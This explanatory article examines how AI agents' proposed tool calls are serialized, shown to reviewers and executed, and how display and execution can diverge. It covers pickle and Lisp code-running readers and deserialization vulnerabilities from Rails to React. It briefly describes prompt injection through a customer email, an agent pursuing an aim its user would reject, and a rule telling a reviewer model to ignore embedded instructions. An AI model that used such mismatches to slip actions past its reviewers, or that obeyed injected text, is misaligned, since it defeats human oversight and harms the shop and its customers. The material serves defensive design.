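# Deserialization and the review of AI agents' actions

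## How an agent's proposed action is reviewed and run

Serialization turns a program's data into bytes or text that can be stored or sent elsewhere. Deserialization turns those bytes or text back into data or objects. Almost all software does both, and AI agents could not work without them. In an agent, a language model chooses actions and other software carries them out. The model produces only text, so another program has to read that text as an instruction before it can issue a refund or delete a file.

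In many organisations, a person or a checking program reviews an agent's proposed action and allows or refuses it before it runs. The reviewer seldom looks at the exact bytes that will run, though. The reviewer sees a rendering of them, and a separate program reads the bytes and acts. The rendering and the action can differ, by accident or by design, so the reviewer can approve one action while a different one runs.

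A proposal is the serialized action that an agent asks to have carried out. The reviewed representation is what the person or checker deciding on the proposal sees. The executor is the program that reads an approved proposal and carries it out.

Take a shop with a support agent. A customer writes that part of order 1042 arrived broken, and the agent proposes a refund of 40 dollars:

```json
{"name": "refund_order", "arguments": {"order_id": 1042, "amount_usd": 40}}
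```

This proposal is a tool call, which names a function and gives its arguments. Tool calls are usually written in JSON, a plain-text format for names, numbers, strings and lists.

### From text to refund

The model can propose `refund_order` only because the shop's developers have described that function to it. OpenAI's *Function calling*, a guide for developers who use the company's models, describes the exchange and includes refunding a lost order among its examples. The application sends the model a request and a list of tools, and the model answers with a tool call. The application then runs its own code with the call's arguments, sends back the result, and receives either a final reply or another call. The model never runs the shop's code. Its tool call is a string of characters, and no money moves unless the application acts on it.

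Next, a framework parses the string. The characters `4` and `0` become the number 40, which a program can compare with a limit or subtract from a balance. In OpenAI's interface, the arguments arrive as JSON text inside a larger response, so the sample code has to parse them separately before it calls the function. OpenAI also recommends a strict mode that makes calls follow the developer's schema, a formal description of the function's arguments and their types. With a suitable schema, `order_id` will reliably be an integer, but no schema can ensure that 1042 is the order the customer complained about.

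Then a policy checks the parsed call. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* describes "tool guardrails", automatic checks that run around a particular function and can examine its arguments. Checks on an agent's input run only for the first agent in a chain, so OpenAI advises developers to put validation next to the tool that creates the side effect. A policy can also determine which calls need a person's approval. In OpenAI's *휴먼인더루프 (HITL)*, a Korean-language guide to human review in the company's agent toolkit, a sample rule receives the parsed parameters of an email and requires approval only if the subject line contains "refund". The shop could write a similar rule that lets refunds under 25 dollars through and holds this one.

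The application now has to show the held call to someone. OpenAI's toolkit gives it the agent's name, the tool's name and the arguments, and the sample program prints the tool's name and arguments in a yes-or-no question. The shop would probably prefer something friendlier, such as "Refund $40.00 on order 1042?" Someone has to write the code that produces that question, and it is separate from the code that issues the refund.

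The reviewer may be a person or another language model. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes a model that reviews coding agents' commands. The model receives the user's task, the interaction history with truncated tool outputs, the raw command and a report of the command's effects. It returns ALLOW or BLOCK with a confidence and a brief reason. *Knowing When to Intervene* (2026) reports an experiment with agents that operate a simulated phone. The experimenters froze each turn that contained tool calls and, with probability one half, sent it to a reviewing model before any call ran. The reviewing model could approve the calls or replace them with a single call or reply. For authorized cybersecurity work, OpenAI advises developers to give a separate reviewer the exact proposed action and only the context needed to evaluate it, and to block the action if the review times out.

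After approval, the executor calls the refund function, the payment provider transfers 40 dollars, and the model receives a line of text reporting the result. OpenAI's *Running agents* describes the whole process as a loop in which the software calls the model, inspects the output, runs any tool calls and repeats until the model gives a final answer.

### The wait for an answer

The person who approves refunds may be unavailable when an agent proposes one. OpenAI's toolkit handles this by recording an interruption instead of running the tool. The application receives the pending calls and a state from which the run can resume. It approves or rejects each call, then continues the same run from that state. OpenAI's *Results and state* describes the state as a saved snapshot. If the review may take time, OpenAI tells developers to "serialize state, store it, and resume later".

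The OpenAI guide to human review does this in a short program. The program pauses on a question about the weather in Oakland, writes its state to a file as text, and reads the file back, with a comment that the loading "could be a different process". It then asks the person to review the call. The question on the screen comes from the copy of the call still in memory, but the run continues from the copy loaded from the file. In the sample, the two copies agree because the program has just made one from the other. In a real deployment, they agree only if the file stays unchanged and the loader rebuilds the call faithfully.

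Besides the pending call, the stored text includes the application's own context, usage figures, the input to tools, data for resuming nested agents, and the approvals themselves. If a reviewer has chosen to approve every later call to some tool for the rest of the run, that decision is saved too and still applies after loading. For approvals that may wait a while, OpenAI suggests storing a version marker with the state, since the developers may change the model, the prompts or the tool definitions in the meantime. A refund saved under one definition of `refund_order` could otherwise resume under another.

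LangGraph, an agent framework from the company LangChain, works in much the same way. It represents an agent as a graph whose nodes are steps of work. A developer who wants approval calls a function named `interrupt` inside a node and can pass it any value that JSON can represent, such as the tool call itself or a sentence about it. According to LangChain's documentation, the framework then saves the state of the graph and waits indefinitely. The application receives the value to show the reviewer, and it resumes the run by supplying the answer and a thread ID, which identifies the state to load.

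The saved state of a paused run is a checkpoint. LangChain's *Checkpointers* lists human review among the features that require checkpoints. In its sample code, a method named `dumps_typed` turns the checkpoint into a type label and a block of bytes, which the database stores in a row, and `loads_typed` turns them back into a checkpoint. The default serializer handles dates, arrays and several kinds of Python object as well as plain JSON values, so more can go wrong during loading. Developers can keep checkpoints in memory while experimenting, but a restart wipes them, so LangChain's *Persistence* recommends persistent storage for production, such as a PostgreSQL database. In a production system, the 40-dollar refund may well be stored as a database row while it awaits review.

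When LangGraph resumes a paused node, it restarts from the node's first line, so any code before the pause runs again. Suppose the shop's node looks up how much of order 1042 is still refundable, sets the refund to that amount and then asks for approval. After the reviewer answers, the node looks up the amount again. If another refund has gone through in the meantime, the executor will receive a different amount from the one shown to the reviewer, even without an attack.

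*Agent-First Tool API* (2026) proposes an enterprise design meant to prevent this sort of change. Its runtime serializes the tool name, the parameters, the entities they refer to and a risk assessment into a snapshot, then sends out the approval request. On approval, it deserializes the snapshot and resumes exactly where it was suspended, "ensuring no parameter drift". This fixes the parameters if the snapshot comes back unaltered, but the order itself can still change. Cloudflare's *Human in the loop* likewise lets developers hold application work in a durable workflow until someone approves it.

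So deserialization is part of the review process. In systems like these, software deserializes the refund at least twice, once when the framework parses the model's text and once when the runtime loads the paused run. The second deserialization can happen after the person has looked at the screen.

### What a display has to do

An approval is useful only if the representation under review accurately shows what the executor will do. We call this property match. We start with a part of it that we can state exactly, because this makes match easier to work with.

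Let x be a message, for instance the text of the refund call. Let d(x) be what the reviewer sees of x, and let e(x, s) be the effect when the executor processes x with the machine in state s. The state is everything else the outcome depends on, such as the order records, the shop's account balance and the installed version of the refund function. A first condition for match is then:

> If d(x) = d(y), then for every state s, e(x, s) and e(y, s) agree in every respect that matters to the reviewer.

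Two messages must look different to a reviewer if they would do different things and the difference matters to that reviewer. A screen that shows only "Refund order 1042?" fails because it looks the same for a $40 refund and a $400 refund. Adding the amount fixes this. The call's internal ID number can be left out as long as no reviewer cares about it. Which details matter depends on the reviewer. A clerk may want the amount and the payee, while an accountant also wants to know which budget the money comes from.

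Degani, Heymann and colleagues (2000) raised a similar question about automated control systems in *Some Formal Aspects of Human-Automation Interaction*, a NASA memorandum that treats the correctness of a display as a mathematical matter of whether it gives operators the necessary information about the machine. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) state a closely related requirement for agents in *Approve What, Exactly?*. Their system first reduces each tool call to a descriptor, a standard record of its effect, and trusted code draws the approval card from that record. They require that "distinct descriptors render as distinct cards". This meets the first condition if the executor acts on the descriptor alone, because identical cards then come from identical descriptors, and the executor does the same thing when given the same descriptor in the same state. The requirement is stricter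 than necessary, since it also separates descriptors whose differences nobody cares about, but it means the designer doesn't have to decide in advance what reviewers care about.

The first condition is still too weak. A screen could meet it by printing each byte of the message as two hexadecimal digits, since different messages would always produce different output. The refund call would begin `7b 22 6e 61 6d 65`, and its amount, 40 dollars, would appear near the end as `34 30`. Hardly any clerk could tell what they were being asked to approve, or notice that `39 30` in the same place would mean 90 dollars.

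Now imagine a file-management agent whose screen always labels "delete" as "keep", and "keep" as "delete". The two actions never share a label, so this screen passes as well, and every approval authorizes the opposite of what the reviewer meant. (If the screen labelled both actions "keep", the condition would catch it.)

Both displays meet the condition because the condition depends only on which messages a display distinguishes, not on what the words mean to the person reading them. Any display that meets it would still do so if its outputs were renamed one for one, into hexadecimal, into Finnish or into their opposites, because the renamed display would distinguish exactly the same messages.

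Match therefore also requires truth and intelligibility. Truth means that the ordinary reading of d(x) is correct about e(x, s). Intelligibility means that the actual reviewer can arrive at that reading in the time available. This depends on the reviewer, since a program that compares two strings of bytes can easily handle hexadecimal. The first condition is still necessary, because a description such as "This will change something on an order" is true and easy to understand but gives the reviewer no basis for a decision.

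Truth also depends on the state s. OpenAI advises developers not to make the model fill in arguments that the application already knows. If the customer has picked an order from a menu, its guide recommends a function `submit_refund()` with no arguments, and lets the application's code supply the order number. This is sensible because it keeps the model from mistyping the number. But the same text now refunds order 1042 in one state and order 1043 in another. This doesn't violate the first condition, because there is only one message to compare. A screen that shows only the proposal doesn't show which order will be refunded, so a useful screen has to look up the order the same way the executor will.

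The answer to that lookup also has to stay correct until the executor runs. LangChain tells developers to re-read outside state, such as prices, inventory and policy, after a long pause and before doing anything that changes the world. Some reviewers never have the state. The reviewing model in *Knowing When to Intervene* got the conversation, the proposal, the tool schemas, the interface's rules and some checks on the arguments, but the experimenters withheld the phone's hidden state. Such a reviewer can judge whether a call fits the request, but it can't directly see the state the call will run on.

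Even a perfect match guarantees only that the reviewer had the facts. Kodathala and colleagues point out that a person can still approve a harmful effect that the card displays accurately. The approval must also be limited to that one action, which requires a separate mechanism.

### Who might be behind a harmful proposal

Someone may mislead the model through text that it reads. The customer's email about order 1042 could contain a sentence asking the model to refund some other order, and a model that receives its instructions and working material as one stream of text may comply. The email's writer influences the proposal only through the model. An automated reviewer may read some of the same text, so the approver in *Shall We Approve?* is told not to follow instructions that it finds in commands, files or outputs.

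Even without outside prompting, the model may pursue an aim that its user would reject. It then controls the full text of the proposal and of any accompanying explanation. Kodathala and colleagues keep the agent's explanation out of the descriptor and confine it to one region of the card, labelled as untrusted. An unintended mistake, such as 1024 for 1042, reaches the reviewer by the same route. A display that accurately shows the proposal exposes such a mistake as well as it exposes deliberate misbehaviour, if the reviewer knows the right number.

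Finally, an outsider may alter the stored data. The executor would then load the altered data even if the model had proposed the right refund and the person had read an accurate screen. On the reference page for LangGraph's default serializer, LangChain warns that an attacker who can write directly to the checkpoint database may be able to trigger code execution when the framework deserializes the data. This is worse than changing a refund from 40 dollars to 400, because the code would run while the checkpoint was loading, before there was a refund to carry out or an amount to check.

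## Formats that run code while being read

Loading a checkpoint can run code because some serialization formats hold instructions as well as values, and a program carries out those instructions when it reads the file. The best-known is pickle, which comes with Python and can save a very wide range of Python objects. The official documentation, Python's *pickle*, warns that malicious pickle data can "execute arbitrary code during unpickling" (loading). Li, Simon and colleagues report that 44.9% of popular models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing machine-learning models, still rely on the format.

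Lisp is a family of programming languages that write both programs and data as nested lists. Its plain-text data can also contain code that runs while the data is being read. With either format, code may run before a program has a finished object to show a reviewer.

### The pickle machine

The JSON text `[10, 20]` describes a list, while a pickle of the same list is a series of steps that build it. The comments in the source code of `pickletools`, Python's module for examining pickles, define a pickle as "a program for a virtual pickle machine". The machine has a stack, where instructions add and remove objects at the top. It also has a memo, a numbered store for objects that the pickle needs again later. The memo lets a pickle record that the same list appears in two places.

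Each instruction is a one-byte code, or opcode, sometimes followed by an argument. The loader's loop, which gopy's *pickle lib detail* reproduces from Python's source, reads one byte, runs the function assigned to that byte, and repeats. Real Python's *pickletools* prints the opcodes for the list above, which push an empty list, mark a place on the stack, push 10 and 20, append everything above the mark to the list, and stop. The result is the object then on top of the stack.

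According to the same source comments, this language has no loops, conditions, arithmetic or function calls, and each opcode runs once, from first to last. But pickle also has to restore objects of classes its designers didn't know about, so it has opcodes that look up a Python class or function by name and call it. It has "no function calls" only in the sense that a pickle can't define a routine of its own and jump to it. It can still call the routines that Python already has.

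A fraction is a harmless example. To save the fraction 3/4, pickle calls a method of the object named `__reduce__`, which returns something to call and the arguments to call it with. Since the change recorded in Python's *bpo-44154*, a fraction returns its own class together with its numerator and denominator. In Python's current default version of the format, the disassembly, a readable listing of the opcodes, looks like this:

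```
    0: \x80 PROTO      5
    2: \x95 FRAME      34
   11: \x8c SHORT_BINUNICODE 'fractions'
   22: \x94 MEMOIZE    (as 0)
   23: \x8c SHORT_BINUNICODE 'Fraction'
   33: \x94 MEMOIZE    (as 1)
   34: \x93 STACK_GLOBAL
   35: \x94 MEMOIZE    (as 2)
   36: K    BININT1    3
   38: K    BININT1    4
   40: \x86 TUPLE2
   41: \x94 MEMOIZE    (as 3)
   42: R    REDUCE
   43: \x94 MEMOIZE    (as 4)
   44: .    STOP
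```

The numbers on the left are positions in the file. The first two lines give the format version and the length of what follows, and the `MEMOIZE` lines save objects in the memo for reuse, which this file doesn't need. The instructions at 11 and 23 push two strings. At 34, the machine takes both strings off the stack, imports the module `fractions` if the program hasn't done so yet, and pushes its class `Fraction`. The instructions from 36 to 40 make a pair out of 3 and 4. At 42, `REDUCE` takes the class and the pair and calls `Fraction(3, 4)`.

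The lookup is at 34 and the call is at 42. Neither opcode is specific to fractions. Python's test suite, in a copy hosted by Chromium, includes a pickle of the complex number 3+0j in which the same two opcodes look up and call `complex`. By default, the loader will import any class or function named in the data. Python's documentation demonstrates this with a pickle that makes the operating system print "hello world" when loaded. The lookup alone can run code, because importing a module for the first time executes its top-level statements.

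Before the change to the `fractions` module, the saved arguments were a single string, so loading called `Fraction('3/4')` and the class had to parse the text. Old and new files therefore contain different instructions, and loading them makes different calls, but the resulting fractions are equal. Someone who looks only at the finished object can't tell which calls produced it.

### Reader macros in Lisp

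A Lisp program normally handles text in two steps. The reader turns the characters `(+ 1 2)` into a list containing the symbol `+` and the numbers 1 and 2. The evaluator can then treat the list as an instruction to add, which gives 3. A program that uses the text only as data stops after the first step, so no addition takes place.

Reader macros allow code to run during the first step. A reader macro is a function attached to a character or pair of characters. When the reader reaches them, it calls the function, which may consume some of the text that follows, and uses whatever the function returns. Most of these functions do routine work. In the table for `#` in *Common Lisp the Language, 2nd Edition*, `#x` introduces a hexadecimal number and `#P` a file path. The table also leaves some combinations, such as `#[`, for programmers to define, so the meaning of a text can depend on which program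 reads it.

The combination `#.` evaluates the expression that comes next. LispWorks' *Sharpsign Dot*, an entry in the online reference known as the Common Lisp HyperSpec, specifies that the evaluation takes place "during the read process". So `#.(+ 1 2)` is already 3 when parsing ends. If the shop from the refund example wrote its proposals in Lisp, one of them could be:

```lisp
(refund-order 1042 #.(+ 30 10))
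```

The reader would return a list containing 40, with no record of the addition. The feature is useful for objects that have no convenient written form, because the programmer can instead write an expression that computes the object.

The value of such an expression can depend on when and where the reader runs. For example, `#.(get-universal-time)` becomes the current time in seconds. If a review program reads that text at noon and the executor reads it at one o'clock, they get numbers that differ by 3,600, even though the text is identical.

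The variable `*read-eval*` controls the feature. According to LispWorks' entry for the variable, it is true by default, and if a program sets it to false, the reader signals an error when it reaches `#.`. Setting it to false has a small drawback, because objects that Lisp would have printed with `#.` need another written form and may have none. The safer setting also protects only developers who know to choose it.

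ACL2, a theorem prover built on Common Lisp, allows a restricted form of the feature. According to ACL2's *Sharp-dot-reader*, its reader accepts `#.` only before the name of a constant the user has already defined. If `*a*` stands for the list `(a b c)`, then `(1 2 #.*a* 3 4)` reads as `(1 2 (A B C) 3 4)`. The text can't start a new computation, but a reviewer still has to look up the constant to know what the text means.

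Clojure, a newer Lisp that runs on the Java platform, writes this feature as `#=` and also leaves it on by default. ClojureDocs' *read-eval* warns that the default setting should "never be used with untrusted sources". Setting `*read-eval*` to false disables `#=` and the syntax that creates records and other typed objects from text. Until version 1.5, text could still run the constructors of Java classes with this setting false, and some constructors open files or network connections.

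Clojure programmers who want only data can use EDN (Extensible Data Notation), a subset of Clojure's syntax that leaves out evaluation. ClojureDocs compares its use to that of JSON or XML, and recommends that developers read untrusted text with `clojure.edn/read-string`. Clojure's core library also has a function named `read-string`, which can evaluate code in the text it reads. A developer who calls the wrong one will see the same results on every ordinary input. The results below for Clojure's evaluating reader follow cljdoc's examples for the `tools.reader` library.

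| Text | Reader | Result when reading ends |
|---|---|---|
| `(+ 1 2)` | Common Lisp | a list of `+`, 1 and 2 |
| `#.(+ 1 2)` | Common Lisp | 3 |
| `#.(+ 1 2)` | Common Lisp, `*read-eval*` false | an error |
| `#=(+ 1 2)` | Clojure | 3 |
| `#=(+ 1 2)` | Clojure, `*read-eval*` false | an error |
| `(+ 1 2)` | EDN | a list of `+`, 1 and 2 |
| `#=(+ 1 2)` | EDN | an error |

### Three moments at which code can run

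Suppose the shop checks every refund against a limit after parsing it and before issuing it. That check may come too late, depending on whether harmful code would run while the program reads the text, builds an object, or uses the finished object.

If the code runs while the text is read, checking the resulting value is too late. With `#.`, the reader evaluates the expression before the check receives its value. That value may be an acceptable 40 even if the expression also did something else. A developer has to act before reading begins, either by choosing a reader that can't evaluate expressions or by examining the raw text.

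Checking the finished object also can't stop code that runs while the object is being built. Python's documentation has a benign example, a class named `TextReader` that prints the lines of a file with their numbers. Pickle can't save an open file, so the class saves only the file's name and the current line number. On loading, pickle calls the class's `__setstate__` method, which reopens the file and reads forward to the saved line. Any check on the loaded `TextReader` happens after the program has opened whichever file was named in the data.

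In principle, a program can parse a message into plain values, check which types they call for, and only then create the objects. Clojure's EDN reader partly supports this by letting the developer supply a default function to handle an unfamiliar type label and its value. Pickle has no separate checking stage. Its machine builds each object as soon as it reaches the relevant opcode, so many objects may exist before it has read the end of the file. Restricted loaders work by letting a developer refuse certain names during lookup.

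Building an object can also skip code that a developer expected to run. By default, pickle restores an object by creating an empty instance and filling in the saved attributes, without calling `__init__`, the method that normally sets up a new object. If the shop has a `Refund` class whose `__init__` rejects amounts over 500 dollars, loading a pickled `Refund` of 5,000 dollars skips that check. The shop needs to check the finished object instead, which in this case is soon enough.

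If the code runs **when the finished object is used**, the application can check the parsed result in time. The function `refund_order` does nothing until the application calls it, so the application can compare 40 with the limit first. However, checking an object also uses it. In Python, printing an object, comparing it with a number or reading one of its attributes can all call methods that its class defines. This is harmless for plain numbers and strings, but riskier if the data determined the class. Security researchers call an ordinary class that becomes harmful in this way a gadget. A check should therefore confirm that the amount is a plain number before comparing it with anything.

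### Hard cases

The distinction between data and programs is useful for deciding which formats to distrust, but a few cases show that it needs some care.

Reading the JSON number `40` runs code, since the parser converts two characters into a number. The number also affects what happens later, because the shop's policy might let a refund of 20 dollars through and hold one of 40. If influencing a computation were enough to make something a program, every input would be one. But `40` can't select a function for the parser to call, because the parser's author wrote all the steps in advance, and they are the same for any number. This suggests a workable test: a message acts as a program for a given reader to the extent that it determines which functions run during reading, beyond those the reader's author built in for every message.

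The test refers to a particular reader because the same characters can be data to one program and code to the next. In a tool call with the argument `{"command": "date"}`, `date` is a four-letter string to the JSON parser but an instruction to print the date to a command shell. According to Python's documentation, deserializing untrusted JSON "does not in itself" create a vulnerability that allows arbitrary code execution. Nothing in the input has run when parsing ends, so a check on the parsed result can still block the command. The check still isn't easy, because it requires understanding shell commands, and a JSON schema can confirm only that the command is a string.

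YAML, a text format common in configuration files, lets a writer put a tag before a value, as in `!money 40`. Whether the tag makes the message a program depends almost entirely on the loader. One loader might keep the tag as a label or reject it. Another might pass 40 to a function the application has registered for `money`. A third might treat tags as class names and, like pickle's reader, build objects of those classes.

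EDN also has tags, and its reader follows the second of these designs, in which the receiving program supplies a table that maps each tag to a function. A message can therefore trigger only functions that the receiving developer listed. That seems acceptable if the functions are simple, though they run before any check on the result. In November 2025, Kirill Chernyshov reported on Clojure's question site that the EDN reader calls these functions even for elements that the text marks for discarding. A discarded element doesn't appear in the parsed result, so checking the result can't reveal that the element's function ran.

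A pickle that holds only the list `[10, 20]` contains no lookup or call opcodes, so loading it is much like parsing the same list from JSON. By the test above, this pickle is data. But the same loader would also accept a pickle that looks up and calls functions. The JSON format guarantees that every message is data, including messages nobody has looked at, whereas someone has to establish this for each pickle file.

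### Inspecting a pickle without loading it

Suppose the shop has stored a paused refund as a pickle, and a cautious reviewer wants to see what is in the file before anyone resumes the run. Loading a pickle can run code, so the reviewer may do damage just by inspecting the file with `python -m pickle`, which loads it and prints the result. In the notation used earlier for match, the program would carry out part of the effect e(x, s) to produce the display d(x), before the reviewer had decided anything.

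I think this argument is decisive against loading.

A pickle can still be inspected without being loaded, because a disassembler can print its opcodes without executing them. Python's *pickletools* documentation recommends disassembly as the safer option for files from untrusted sources, and Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* makes the same point. Disassembly also works better on pickles than on most programs, because the pickle machine can't loop or branch. Every line of the listing runs exactly once and in order, unless an error stops the load, whereas a listing of an ordinary program doesn't show which parts will run.

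For simple files, a `pickletools` listing is enough to show what a pickle will do. The current source of `pickletools` groups together eleven opcodes for lookups, calls and object building, including `STACK_GLOBAL` and `REDUCE`. If a listing contains none of these and no references to outside objects, the pickle can build only basic values such as numbers, strings and lists, which the reviewer can read in the listing.

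When a listing contains a call, it gives the function's name but not its behaviour. Pickle stores functions and classes by name only, and the loading program supplies their code. Python's developers chose this so that a bug fix in a class also reaches objects saved before the fix. Batchelder's *Pickle's nine flaws* includes "Appears to pickle code" in its list. For the reviewer, storing only names means that the same file can have different effects on two machines with different versions of a library.

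The disassembly of the `TextReader` example would include the class's name, the file name `hello.txt`, the line number 2 and the opcode `BUILD`, but it wouldn't show whether loading the object opens a file. If the class defines `__setstate__`, `BUILD` calls that method, which in this case opens a file. Otherwise, `BUILD` just copies the saved values into the object. The opcode looks the same in both cases, so the reviewer has to find the class's source code, in the version the executor has installed, to learn which will happen.

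A pickle can refer to an outside object, such as a database record, by a persistent ID, which the loading application's code interprets. It can also refer to a class by a number instead of a name, using a registry that the loading program keeps. A disassembler can print the ID or the number, but the reviewer needs the application's code or its registry to know what it refers to.

Reviewing the names of imports is still worthwhile. Hugging Face lists the imports in any pickled file on its site, and a model file that imports a function for running shell commands would deserve suspicion. An unfamiliar name is harder to judge. Trail of Bits' *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) points out that scanners that look for known unsafe imports would need a list covering virtually all Python libraries, which is impossible in practice.

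A reviewer could also load the file on an isolated machine and watch what it does. This limits the damage and can reveal behaviour that the listing leaves out. But it shows only what the file does in that machine's state, and the executor will load the file in a different state, with its own files, library versions and credentials.

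## Object-building readers and their record of vulnerabilities

Pickle's loader is an object-building reader, a deserializer that lets the data determine which classes to instantiate or which functions to call. Java, .NET, PHP and Ruby have had object-building readers too, and for years developers used them on data from the open internet. Most of the resulting vulnerabilities are unrelated to AI, but they matter here because programs also have to rebuild proposals and checkpoints from messages, and some agent frameworks have used object-building readers to do this.

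### How an ordinary class becomes a gadget

The refund shop might keep a queue of outgoing email. Each email is an object of the class `QueuedEmail`, which stores an address and a text. The object resumes sending whenever a program loads it from disk, so that a restart doesn't lose any mail. The class works as intended, but its programmer assumed that only the mail queue would load these objects and that the address would always come from the shop's own code.

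Suppose another part of the shop reads refund requests with an object-building reader. The refund code expects a `Refund`, but the message determines which class the reader creates. If the message names `QueuedEmail`, the shop sends an email to whatever address the message contains before the refund code detects that the object is the wrong type. `QueuedEmail` is now a gadget, although its code is unchanged.

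A class that is harmless alone can also be harmful when combined with others. One object can hold another and call its methods during loading, so whoever writes the data can choose both classes and produce behaviour that neither class's author considered. Researchers call such a sequence of calls a gadget chain. A server with 10,000 installed classes has 100 million ordered pairs, and most of the classes probably come from libraries that the server's developers have never read. The reader can usually create objects of any installed class, even one the application never uses.

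Public lists of chains are incomplete too. *Improving Java Deserialization Gadget Chain Mining via Overriding-Guided Object Generation* (2023) reports a collection of 86 publicly known chains covering 18 Java applications. The best-known public repository lacked 52 of them, so a developer who tested against only that repository would have tried fewer than half.

### The weakness class CWE-502

MITRE, an American non-profit, maintains a catalogue of types of software flaw called the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE). Its entry for deserialization of untrusted data, *CWE-502*, covers any product that "deserializes untrusted data without sufficiently ensuring that the resulting data will be valid".

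This wording suggests checking the result, but that check comes too late in one of MITRE's own examples of bad code, where a Python server unpickles a login token before checking the signature inside it.

GCVE's *CWE-502*, a page in a public vulnerability database, listed 5,811 vulnerabilities of this type in late October 2026. The type ranks 15th in the latest annual ranking, MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025), up from 16th the year before. The ranking is based on 39,080 vulnerability records, according to MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Key Insights* (2025).

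The total of 5,811 can't show how often such readers fail, because nobody counts the programs that use them without incident. Known attacks are better evidence of harm. According to the ranking, this weakness accounts for 11 entries in the US government's catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers have exploited, and only three of the other 24 weaknesses have more.

### From Rails to React

The developers of Ruby on Rails, a framework for building websites, treated the parameters of a web request as text with some convenient conversions. A request in XML, a text format with labelled elements, could give a value a type, as in `<amount type="integer">40</amount>`, and Rails would turn the characters into the number 40 before the application saw them. In January 2013, *Multiple vulnerabilities in parameter parsing in Action Pack* (Patterson, 2013) announced that some of these conversions were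 unsafe for data from users. One of them parsed the value as YAML, and Ruby's YAML reader could at that time build objects of classes named in the text. A developer who knew that XML itself can't create Ruby objects might therefore not have realized that an XML request to their server could.

The vulnerability, CVE-2013-0156, affected every version of Rails. The fix removed the XML parser's YAML conversion and another that created symbols, which are Ruby's internal names, but kept ordinary conversions such as integers. Some applications had also turned on a feature that read whole requests as YAML. Patterson wrote to their developers that "there is no fix for YAML object injection" except to disable the feature. Ruby's YAML library later changed its ordinary loading function, which from version 4.0 builds only basic types unless the developer permits others.

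Java's built-in serialization had a similar problem without the nested formats. Developers tended to think of a serialized Java object as a record whose bytes fill in the fields of a class they already know. In their January 2015 talk *Marshalling Pickles*, Gabriel Lawrence and Chris Frohoff showed how an application that deserializes untrusted objects could end up running an attacker's code. Some of their gadgets came from Apache Commons Collections, a popular library of data structures. The talk attracted little attention until that November, when researchers at FoxGlove Security demonstrated the problem in several widely used Java servers, including Oracle's WebLogic (CVE-2015-4852). WebLogic accepted serialized objects over the network and created instances of the classes they named, and its installed libraries included Commons Collections.

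Oracle responded by blocking particular classes. The library's maintainers released a version in which the risky classes cannot be deserialized by default, but argued that the underlying fault lay with applications that deserialize untrusted data. I think the maintainers were right, because neither change stopped readers from creating objects of other classes. Oracle had to issue further fixes in 2016 for classes its list had missed.

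*An In-depth Study of Java Deserialization Remote-Code Execution Exploits and Vulnerabilities* (2022) reports tests of 19 publicly known exploits on more than 256,000 combinations of libraries and Java versions. When an attack needs several libraries, patching one of them may stop it, but attackers can still combine the unpatched ones with other gadgets. Some libraries went unpatched for more than ten years. The study also analysed 104 published vulnerabilities in Java applications and found that some of the patches did not work.

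Moving from Java's binary format to JSON might look like a solution. Alvaro Muñoz and Oleksandr Mirosh tested this idea in *Friday the 13th: JSON Attacks* (2017), a study of JSON libraries for Java and .NET. JSON has no notion of a class, but some libraries add one. They write the class's name in an extra field so that they can later restore an object of exactly the same type. In the convention of Json.NET, a popular .NET library, a refund might look like this:

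```json
{"$type": "Shop.Refund, Shop", "order_id": 1042, "amount_usd": 40}
```

An ordinary JSON parser treats `$type` as a string like any other. A library that supports type names uses it to choose a class and create an object of that class. The library then fills in the object's fields, often by calling methods that can do more than set a value. Muñoz and Mirosh found that some libraries did this by default and others only in certain configurations. Json.NET ignores type names unless a developer turns them on. Some libraries also compare the named class with the type the application expects, but this check restricts very little if the expected type is "object".

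The study covered many libraries, so no single fix followed. The developers of Jackson, a Java library, spent years adding newly discovered gadget classes to a blocklist, then in 2019 let applications instead list the types they accept. The problem persists in programs that let messages specify which types to create. Exploit Intel's *CWE-502*, a list of recent vulnerabilities, includes CVE-2026-41855, a 2026 case in which the Spring framework deserialized messages unsafely through Jackson.

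So knowing that an agent's tool calls are in JSON isn't enough. A schema that forbids unexpected fields would reject the `$type` line above, provided the check runs on plain parsed values before the text reaches a library that acts on type names.

A vulnerability from December 2025 involved something much closer to a tool call. React is a JavaScript library for building user interfaces, and its Server Functions let code in a browser call a function on a server. React's *Critical Security Vulnerability in React Server Components* (2025) explains that React turns the browser's call into a web request, which the server turns back into a function call. A flaw in this decoding, CVE-2025-55182, let anyone run code on an affected server without logging in, and it received the maximum severity score of 10.0. Applications that supported the wider system of Server Components could be vulnerable even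 if their developers had written no Server Functions.

React encodes the arguments of such a call in its own format, which is built on JSON. Developers could easily mistake these arguments for plain data, since JavaScript's standard JSON parser produces nothing else. *Weaponizing And Defending The React Flight Protocol* (Pawar, 2026) describes how a message can refer to another part of itself and give a path of properties for the server to follow. JavaScript objects have their own properties and also inherit some from built-in objects that the whole program shares. The vulnerable code followed both kinds, so a path could lead out of the message and into those built-in objects.

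The fix makes React check that a property belongs to the object itself before following it. Pawar considers this correct but thinks it "treats the symptom", because the message still directs the lookup. Eight days after the first advisory, React's *Denial of Service and Source Code Exposure in React Server Components* (2025) announced further vulnerabilities in the same packages, including the versions with the first fix. This gives Pawar's view limited support, since the new flaws were less serious and researchers naturally look harder at code that has just failed.

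The React team published a fix four days after receiving the vulnerability report. Microsoft's *Defending against the CVE-2025-55182 (React2Shell) vulnerability in React Server Components* (2025) dates the first exploitation the company detected to December 5, two days after the fix. Most of the successful exploits were authorized security tests, but Microsoft also identified several hundred compromised machines. Default configurations were vulnerable, so an application could be exploited even if its developers had made no mistake.

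### Filters in Java and removal in .NET

Java kept its object-building reader and gave developers a way to restrict it. JEP 290, a change to the platform that arrived with Java 9 in 2017 and also reached older versions, lets a program attach a filter to deserialization. The reader runs the filter before it creates an object. The filter can allow or reject the class, and it can set limits on such things as the size of arrays and the depth of nesting. For a simple refund object, the rule could be:

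```
shop.Refund;!*
```

This filter allows only the class `shop.Refund`, so a message that named `QueuedEmail` would fail before the shop sent any mail. The filter doesn't check field values, though, so a refund of 5,000 dollars would still get through and need a later check.

A large program may deserialize data in many places, some of them inside libraries that its developers can't edit. A single filter for the whole program has to allow everything that any of these places needs. JEP 415, which came with Java 17 in 2021, lets the program choose a filter for each act of deserialization according to its context. Both kinds of filter still depend on developers, since Java doesn't apply a restrictive filter to ordinary deserialization by default.

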